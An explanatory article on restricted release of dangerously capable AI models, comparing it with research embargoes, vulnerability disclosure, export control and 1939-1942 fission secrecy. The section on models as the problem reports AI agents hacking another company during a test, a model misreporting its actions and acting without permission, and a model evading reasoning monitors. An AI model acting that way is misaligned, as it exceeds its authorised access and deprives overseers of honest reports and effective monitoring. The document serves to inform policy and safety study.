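# Restricted release of dangerously capable AI models, and the precedents of embargoed research, vulnerability disclosure and export control

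## What restricted release means and what it is compared with

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to selected organisations. This was a restricted release, in which a developer makes a model, or some of its abilities, available only to selected users. The usual alternative is general availability, where any ordinary customer can use the model. AI companies had held models back before, but since April 2026 several have done so with their strongest models.

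Anthropic restricted the model's release mainly for reasons of computer security. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful purposes, because software makers can use it to repair their products and criminals can use it to break into them. Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. It chose to do this, although its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it.

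A developer that restricts release hopes to gain a head start, which is the time between the first restricted use of a capability and its wide availability from any source. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the partner programme, predicts that similar abilities will spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Defenders would have to find and repair flaws in the meantime. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract interest in it, but he accepted the restriction because he found the security risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

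The developer of a dangerously capable model has to decide whether to restrict its release, what to withhold, from whom and for how long, and how to widen access later. A government may then impose its own decisions. Scientists, security researchers and trade officials have made similar decisions about other dangerous knowledge and technology, which is why people draw on their experience when they argue about AI models.

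### From internal use to downloadable weights

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Anyone who has this file can run the model without its developer. Most of what a developer can undo after a release depends on who has the file.

The narrowest option is internal use, in which only the developer's own staff work with the model. Mythos Preview began this way. Anthropic recounts that staff received an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. By the time Anthropic announced the model in April, many partners had been using it for several weeks. Internal use is a limited precaution because it keeps out malicious customers but does nothing about a model that misbehaves by itself. In November, the Axios article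 *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported alarm among staff at both companies. Yeni Şafak's summary of the article, *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, says some insiders were asking whether future models should stay internal permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

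Vetted hosted access is the next step outward. The developer checks who customers are before letting them use the model over the internet, and the weights stay on servers run by or for the developer. The partners of April 2026 reached Mythos Preview this way, directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hosted access also lets the developer monitor what customers do. For the version current in November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default under which the company keeps customers' usage data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

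General hosted access with safeguards opens the same kind of service to everybody. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules meant to stop harmful use of a model. One common filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges risky. Claude Fable 5.2, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.2, is a heavily safeguarded example. The two products share one underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In Fable, classifiers block requests to write attack code or probe a system for weaknesses, along with most biology research tasks, and an older, less capable Claude model answers instead. Both products start at $8 per million tokens (chunks of text) going in and $40 per million coming out, so Mythos customers have to pass vetting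 but don't pay a higher starting price.

Restricted release can therefore mean withholding certain abilities of a model that is otherwise on sale. The classifiers that do this also block people with honest purposes. Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, according to Help Net Security, which suggests there had been much room for adjustment. Safeguards can fail against a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past them. The line between the vetted and public products can also blur. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without going through the company's vetting programme for security professionals, but only inside Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws.

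The widest form of release is to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that anyone with enough computing power can then use the model however they like, including for cyberattacks.

Only this last option is irreversible. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten a classifier, close an account or switch the model off. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 after a US government order. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer no longer controls those copies. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, explain that users can jailbreak such a model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, at little cost. Even well-meaning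 users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it. Licence terms are a poor substitute for control. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

The clearest case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but it still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

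Hosted access is only partly reversible, though. A developer that cuts off a customer stops future use, but it can't undo what the customer has already done, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software or using the model's answers to train a rival model.

Even a company with a strong commitment to open weights has begun to treat the last option differently. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy with three tiers. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes them in detail:

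- If a model is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish its weights.
- If it equals or beats that model but falls short of the global frontier, DeepSeek must first analyse it against the company's red lines, reduce the risks, test it without guardrails and give explicit approval.
- If it reaches the frontier, the weights stay private unless DeepSeek can show a sufficient safety margin and record this internally.

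DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The test without guardrails makes sense, since downstream users could run the model that way. The tiers are less reassuring because they compare a model with what other companies have already released, so the bar for the strictest treatment rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

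### Staged release and restricted release

Restricted release describes who has access to a model at a given moment. Staged release means releasing a model in steps, to more users or in more capable versions, with a decision before each step. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

OpenAI made "staged release" a familiar phrase with its language model GPT-2. It published the weights of four versions during 2019, with 124 million parameters (individual weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Each version was available to everyone as soon as it was published, and OpenAI looked for problems before publishing the next. According to *Staged release*, a forum post on the history of the term, its meaning has since become vaguer. For hosted models, it can mean releasing a weaker version first, giving a small number of users access first,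 or leaving certain features, such as fine-tuning, out of the first version.

The same post also gives a reason to doubt the need for staged release. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, releasing it gradually brings little benefit, and a developer that tests thoroughly and monitors use well may not need stages at all. The argument makes an exception for the point at which a modest advance could make catastrophic misuse possible. It also depends heavily on each advance being small, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump in capabilities than most earlier releases.

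The release of Mythos Preview was restricted, and it turned out to be staged as well. About 50 partners had the model in April, and on 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an extension to roughly 150 more organisations. These stages did not lead to general availability. Anthropic had ruled that out for Mythos Preview in April, when it said its eventual goal was to release other, equally capable models widely, with better safeguards.

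### Three older practices

An embargo is an agreement to hold back information until a set date or until some condition is met. Most research embargoes only affect timing, as when a journal sends a paper to reporters a few days early and they agree to print nothing before publication day. Scientists have occasionally used embargoes to keep dangerous information from spreading. In 1940 American physicists held back papers on nuclear fission for fear of helping Germany. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods from studies that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Such arrangements depend on a small group of people who know the information and mostly enforce the agreement themselves, and they cannot prevent someone outside the group from making the same discovery.

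By the custom of coordinated disclosure, a security researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes the details after the maker fixes it or after a deadline, commonly 90 days. The deadline puts pressure on makers who would prefer to do nothing. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, and it separately followed this older custom for the flaws the model found. It reported them to the people who maintain the software, and for many unrepaired flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the text of the report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the report by April.

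Under export control law, a government lists goods, software and technology that exporters need a licence to send to certain foreign places or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the list for dual-use items, and violators risk fines and prison. An export can also take place within the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country, known as a deemed export. Export control was only an analogy for restricting AI models until June 2026, when the US government applied it to two of Anthropic's models.

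| | Research embargo | Coordinated disclosure | Export control | Restricted model release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is withheld | A finding, or the method behind it | The details of a software flaw | Listed goods, software and technology | A model, or its riskiest abilities |
| From whom | Everyone outside a small circle of researchers, editors and reviewers | Everyone except the finder and the software's maker | Certain foreign places and persons | Everyone the developer has not approved |
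| Who decides | Researchers and journals, sometimes on government advice | The finder, usually in agreement with the maker | A government | The developer, unless a government steps in |
| For how long | Until an agreed date or condition | Often up to 90 days | No fixed term | Usually no fixed term |
| What ends it | Publication, or discovery by someone else | A fix or the deadline | A licence for one buyer, or a change to the list | A decision by the developer, or an equal model from another source |
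| How it is enforced | Professional norms and editors' decisions | Mutual trust, and the finder's freedom to publish | Customs checks, fines and prison | Control of the servers, identity checks, contracts and monitoring |

A company that hosts its own AI model can watch every request, so it can see more of how its product is used than anyone in the other columns. An editor cannot see what readers do with a paper, and a licensing officer rarely sees what happens to a machine after delivery. The company loses this advantage once it hands over the weights.

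The precedents fit less well in the row on who decides. Unlike an export official, an AI developer sells what it restricts, so it loses revenue with every customer it turns away and may gain some prestige from doing so. It also usually faces no deadline. A software maker that delays fixing a flaw knows roughly when the finder will publish, while an AI developer can keep a model restricted for as long as it likes, or until a competitor catches up.

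### Restricted releases from 2019 to 2026

The early cases below concern whole models. From June 2026, Anthropic released its models in pairs, with a Mythos version for vetted organisations and a public Fable version that had stronger safeguards.

- **February to November 2019:** OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps and held back the largest version until the end.
- **June 2020:** OpenAI offered GPT-3 by hosted access to applicants from a waiting list.
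- **February 2023:** Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers, and copies reached the open internet within about a week.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive security work.
- **By 24 April 2026:** GPT-Rosalind was also under restricted access, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026).
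- **June 2026:** Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners and launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, a pairing that *Behold Mythos!* describes.
- **September 2026:** Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations; mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* dates the public Fable 5.1 to 1 September.
- **30 September 2026:** Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
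- **9 November 2026:** Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and Fable 5.2 to everyone, a date given in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

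## Judging whether a model needs restricting

A dangerous ability is not enough to justify restricting a model. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a restriction costs honest users something and protects nobody. A developer can work through the question in five steps:

1. Name the harm, including who would cause it and how. "Cyberattacks" is too vague to test, but a developer can test whether an untrained person could use the model to break into a company's network.
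2. Measure whether the model can do the harmful task, or the hardest parts of it.
3. Compare the model with what people already have, such as search engines, ordinary software and other AI models. The risk that the model adds on top of these is its marginal risk.
4. Ask whether safeguards would reduce the added risk enough for general availability.
5. Weigh what honest users would lose if they could not use the model.

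*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed a framework for assessing the risk of publishing model weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six parts: specify the threat, analyse the risk that exists without open models, analyse existing defences, present evidence of marginal risk, work out how hard that risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. A developer that hosts its own model also needs to assess its safeguards, which are an extra defence. The framework leaves out the benefits of releasing a model and the downsides of withholding it, so *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* cautions against basing release decisions on it alone.

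Most disputes are about marginal risk. Both sides usually accept that a model can write a convincing lie or find a flaw in a program, but they disagree about how much this adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The answer depends on which tools the model is compared with and who is using them. A model that looks alarming compared with last year's free models can look unremarkable compared with a rival's latest product, and an expert can do more with the older tools than a novice can. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* assessed the marginal risk of two kinds of misuse. It found little in one, where defenders could also use AI, and considerable marginal risk in the other, where defence seemed hard.

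Most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Even a good comparison at release doesn't show how much harm an open-weight model could cause later, because users may fine-tune it or find new jailbreaks.

### GPT-2

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI worried people would use GPT-2 to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI published the smallest first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes this staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

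OpenAI spent part of that time measuring the capability. Cornell University researchers Kreps and McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article and had each of the three larger versions write 20 continuations. They picked the most readable few and asked people whether they were credible. Readers judged the samples from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two largest versions around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real articles. In a follow-up, the researchers stopped picking the best samples by hand, since a spammer would probably automate the process. This time, the improvement from the 774-million-parameter version to the largest was smaller than the improvement from the 355-million version to the 774-million one. Some readers noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

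The results on detection were mixed. A simple classifier could tell GPT-2's text from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest version of the model but only 74% for the largest. Guessing would give 50%. OpenAI then built a detector from another language model, RoBERTa, that was about 95% accurate on the largest version. An adversary could still make detection harder. In one test, a detector based on GPT-2 itself was 83% to 85% accurate, but this fell to 76% after researchers fine-tuned the text generator on Amazon reviews.

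These studies show that GPT-2 could deceive people, but OpenAI also had to consider what a propagandist could do without it. Large websites already caught human-written spam by checking things like how many accounts shared an internet address, and this works equally well on machine-written spam. Other people could also build similar models. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. By November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could replicate the results whether or not OpenAI released the model.

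OpenAI also looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse but no direct evidence of it. They showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that states and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. Also, nobody outside a few partner institutions could misuse the largest version while OpenAI was holding it back, so nine months without direct evidence of misuse could mean that the fear was exaggerated or that the restriction worked.

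Safeguards could not have done much, because OpenAI was publishing weights. Withholding the weights had a real but modest downside. Developers who had already built tools for completing code and helping writers on the smaller versions had to wait for the better ones.

The staged release "sparked debate" (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023), and some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. The measurements cannot settle whether that was its motive. But the publicity seems to have had a downside, as Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the announcement prompted the forum discussions of misuse.

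Involving people who do not work for the developer can make such claims more credible. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model, so that testers could report unflattering findings without fear of losing access.

The case for restricting GPT-2 was weak by November 2019. The largest version was only slightly better than one already public, students had built their own, and misuse had not become widespread. This was harder to know in February, before anyone had done the studies.

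### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic feared that a model would help people attack software, a more specific danger than fake news and potentially a much worse one. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of it. Many more people can find a vulnerability than can write a working exploit for it. The most valuable vulnerabilities are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't repaired. A widely available model that could find zero-days and write the exploits would give these abilities to people who never had them.

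*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. In one test, the models had to write exploits for Firefox flaws already fixed in a newer version. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In another test, the researchers ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data, across about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash it caused on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher.

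The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the attack.

| Test | Who ran it | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
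| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | Carlini and colleagues | 2 | 181 |
| Fully patched programs brought under complete control | Carlini and colleagues | 0 | 10 |
| Simulated network attacks finished, out of 10 attempts | AISI | 0 | 3 |
| Average steps finished, out of 32 | AISI | 16 | 22 |

The improvement is much larger in Anthropic's tests than in AISI's. AISI's increase from 16 to 22 steps is significant but does not look like a fundamental change in capability, whereas Anthropic's increase from 2 exploits to 181 might. The two organisations measured different abilities, with AISI testing whether a model could chain together many steps of an attack and Anthropic's Firefox test isolating the writing of exploits.

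AISI's simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers.

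Anthropic's evidence has a different weakness in that outsiders could not check most of it. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired in April, so the company could not responsibly describe them. Security contractors it hired reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic also reported that engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. People who work at an AI company are not typical amateurs, but this kind of evidence is useful because it concerns who could do the harm.

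#### The argument over cheaper models

The most widely cited objection came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the relevant code for two flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight, including the smallest, which cost $0.11 per million tokens, recognised the first flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully worked out the second, a subtler flaw that had been in another operating system, OpenBSD, for 27 years. Fort concluded that the system around a model, which decides where to look and checks the results, matters more than the model.

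This argument about marginal risk would be strong if the cheap models had done the same job as Mythos Preview, but theirs was easier. Anthropic gave its model a whole program and asked it to find a vulnerability, while AISLE gave the cheap models the function containing the flaw and, for the OpenBSD flaw, a hint about what to consider. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), describes how another security company, Semgrep, tried to make the comparison fairer. Semgrep pointed several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to the right files and simply told them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw.

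Fort's own follow-up test showed that the models also raise false alarms. He gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Three reported a flaw every time, and only one never did. A tool like this would overwhelm software maintainers. Fort accepts the point and says that the surrounding system has to catch such errors. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the company later built a simple scanner that found the FreeBSD flaw with small models and without being told where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that AISLE made no such claim about the harder OpenBSD flaw.

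A second objection is that a rival model of similar strength was available to anyone. In May, the security expert Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. (Schneier apparently advises AISLE, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*.) If the comparison is right, by May the restriction was withholding capabilities that attackers could largely get elsewhere, although this would not make Anthropic's decision in April a mistake.

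The reply is that the two models are similar at general hacking but not at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Mythos Preview achieved complete control in 16 to 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two. XBOW, another security company, found Mythos Preview substantially better at finding flaws in websites when both models could only read the code. GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run in both comparisons, and XBOW thought it was probably the better choice for most purposes.

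Results from real software are mixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had Mythos Preview scan his code, and it found one minor flaw. He called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But curl is unusually well checked, and earlier AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in it, so few may have remained. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, including 271 found by Mythos Preview.

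I find it hard to read all this as a simple win for either side

The sceptics and Anthropic are mostly talking about different abilities. The sceptics have good evidence that cheaper models can do much of the work of finding flaws, at least inside a well-designed system. They have much less evidence that these models can build exploits. Fort asked his models how they would exploit a flaw but never had them build anything, and The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models hunt the* notes that neither his report nor a similar one rules out an advantage for Mythos Preview in exploitation. This is also the ability that worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) singles out the model's capacity to combine flaws into complete attacks.

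One of Fort's points even supports Anthropic's case. He argues that defenders need to find and repair flaws far more often than they need to write exploits. If cheap models are good enough for that, then defenders without access to Mythos Preview lose less from the restriction than attackers do. But skilled attackers can find flaws with a cheap model and write the exploits themselves, so the restriction matters most against people who lack that skill.

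Safeguards were the remaining alternative to a restriction. Anthropic said in its April announcement, which Willison quotes, that it still had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would try them first on a less risky model. Such safeguards are difficult to design because the skills that make a model better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them. The restriction left every maintainer outside the partner programme without the model's benefits, and Fort worried that it would concentrate an important defensive tool in one company's hands.

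### From evidence to thresholds

Some developers decide in advance which capabilities will require stronger protection, so that they don't have to argue the question from scratch for every model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

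In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

- It can find zero-days and develop working exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

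In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had treated a model that way. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It confirmed the designation on 1 September.

The evidence came partly from a benchmark and partly from expert judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws might have been in the model's training data. The company built a new version of the benchmark from 20 more recent flaws, and during that test Astra discovered and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that were not part of it. Experts also had Astra test a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

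A threshold like this simplifies the decision, but it does not take existing tools into account, so a model would be Critical even if competitors sold equally capable ones. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must strengthen its protections, but this does not by itself require the developer to restrict the release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly and limited only its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, although its own rules did not require this.

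OpenAI relied on safeguards to justify the broad release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, so OpenAI added classifiers and monitoring. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged its limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate defensive work.

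Anthropic has comparable thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, with CB-1 covering help with known weapons and CB-2 covering help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Deciding where such a threshold falls clearly takes a good deal of judgement. Developers can also change their thresholds. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

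### When the model itself is the problem

A developer may withhold a model because people could misuse it, or because it behaves unreliably even for people with good intentions. OpenAI treats these as separate routes to harm and plans separate protections for them.

The second route became an obvious concern in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, while working on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, which gave models extremely difficult tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

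In September OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. In an interview carried by Mint in *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in two ways. It was less honest about which actions it had and hadn't taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that stops too readily is "lazy" and gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor, but not reliable enough to release.

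Several steps of the test work differently here. The relevant baseline is the developer's previous model, because customers could keep using it. Vetting customers helps much less, since the model gives an honest bank the same misleading report as it gives a criminal. Even internal use carries the risk, since many of the known incidents involved models that OpenAI never meant to release. There is also less reason to suspect the developer of seeking publicity, because announcing that a new product misreports its own work, a day before a developer conference, does little to promote it.

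Unreliable conduct is also harder to measure than a capability, which a model can prove by, for example, writing a working exploit. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra respected limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol but was also better at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of trouble. GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers instructed it to.

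OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards, which caused a delay of nearly two months.

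## Deciding what to withhold: the record of atomic and virus research

A developer that restricts a model must also decide how much to withhold. Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview, while OpenAI withheld only some abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Scientists with dangerous findings have had a similar choice between keeping a discovery secret and announcing it without the details needed to repeat the work. Both approaches have sometimes failed, usually because someone who hadn't agreed to withhold the information already had it, or because nobody had worked out how to get it to the people who needed it.

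### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In January 1939 physicists in New York heard that researchers in Europe had split the uranium atom, a process called fission. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could set it off. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, it would start a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently arrived in New York without a job, had worried about this for years. In 1935 he had proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists received the idea coolly, according to the historian Weart in *Scientists with a secret*. They thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he had in mind, and they found scientific secrecy alien.

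Szilard tried again in February 1939 with a letter to Frédéric Joliot, who was studying fission in Paris. The letter said only that a cable might follow asking Joliot to hold back his results. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about fission without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

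The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he reluctantly asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. At the end of March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full proposal. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised to support the plan.

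Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the funding it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. And he thought the secret was already out, because an American news service had wrongly reported that physicists in Washington had made the French discovery first.

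The French refusal was enough to end the proposal to withhold results, and Columbia released its papers. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission produces. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart thinks the French might have taken the proposal more seriously if Fermi or another leading physicist had sent it.

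The outbreak of war made secrecy much easier to accept. By the end of 1939 scientists in France, Germany and Britain were holding back work on fission, but Americans were still publishing. When Szilard asked a US government committee for help in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard withheld a paper of his own and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof. He recognised that withholding work was a sacrifice for people without an established reputation and proposed paying them compensation.

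In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had taken the first step towards producing plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. They hadn't realised that their work was relevant to weapons. Protests from other scientists helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to organise a voluntary system in which journal editors sent papers on fission to his committee before publishing them. Committee members read the papers by post, approved the harmless ones and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit, so nobody had to give up credit permanently.

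Within a few weeks the system covered all American research on fission, without any government involvement. It worked so quickly because nearly every important American physics paper passed through one journal. The *Physical Review* did not publish the paper announcing the discovery of plutonium until several months after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to an account quoted in *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, a post by karvind on the technology site Slashdot.

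The best evidence that secrecy helped concerns carbon. Anderson and Fermi had measured how many neutrons it absorbs and found the number low enough for carbon to work in a nuclear reactor. Fermi thought that hiding the figure was absurd, but a senior colleague asked him to keep it quiet. Later that year German scientists got the figure wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never managed to get enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He is right to be cautious, because nobody knows what the Germans would have done with it. Still, the figure was close to an ideal secret, because a rival needed that specific result and had got it wrong.

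The silence also alerted a Soviet physicist to the American bomb project. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits by itself. The paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists, according to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books. In early 1942 Flerov went to a library to look for responses from foreign scientists and found none. He also noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

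Soviet spies had already sent home reports on the British bomb project, so it is hard to say how much Flerov's letter mattered. But his inference was correct, and he made it without seeing any secret documents.

### Secrecy by default and the *Progressive* case

After the war, Congress replaced the physicists' voluntary arrangement with a law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A document normally becomes secret only when an official decides it should be, but under the Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their materials is secret from the moment it exists until officials decide to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". As written, the Act even covers information that a private citizen works out from library books.

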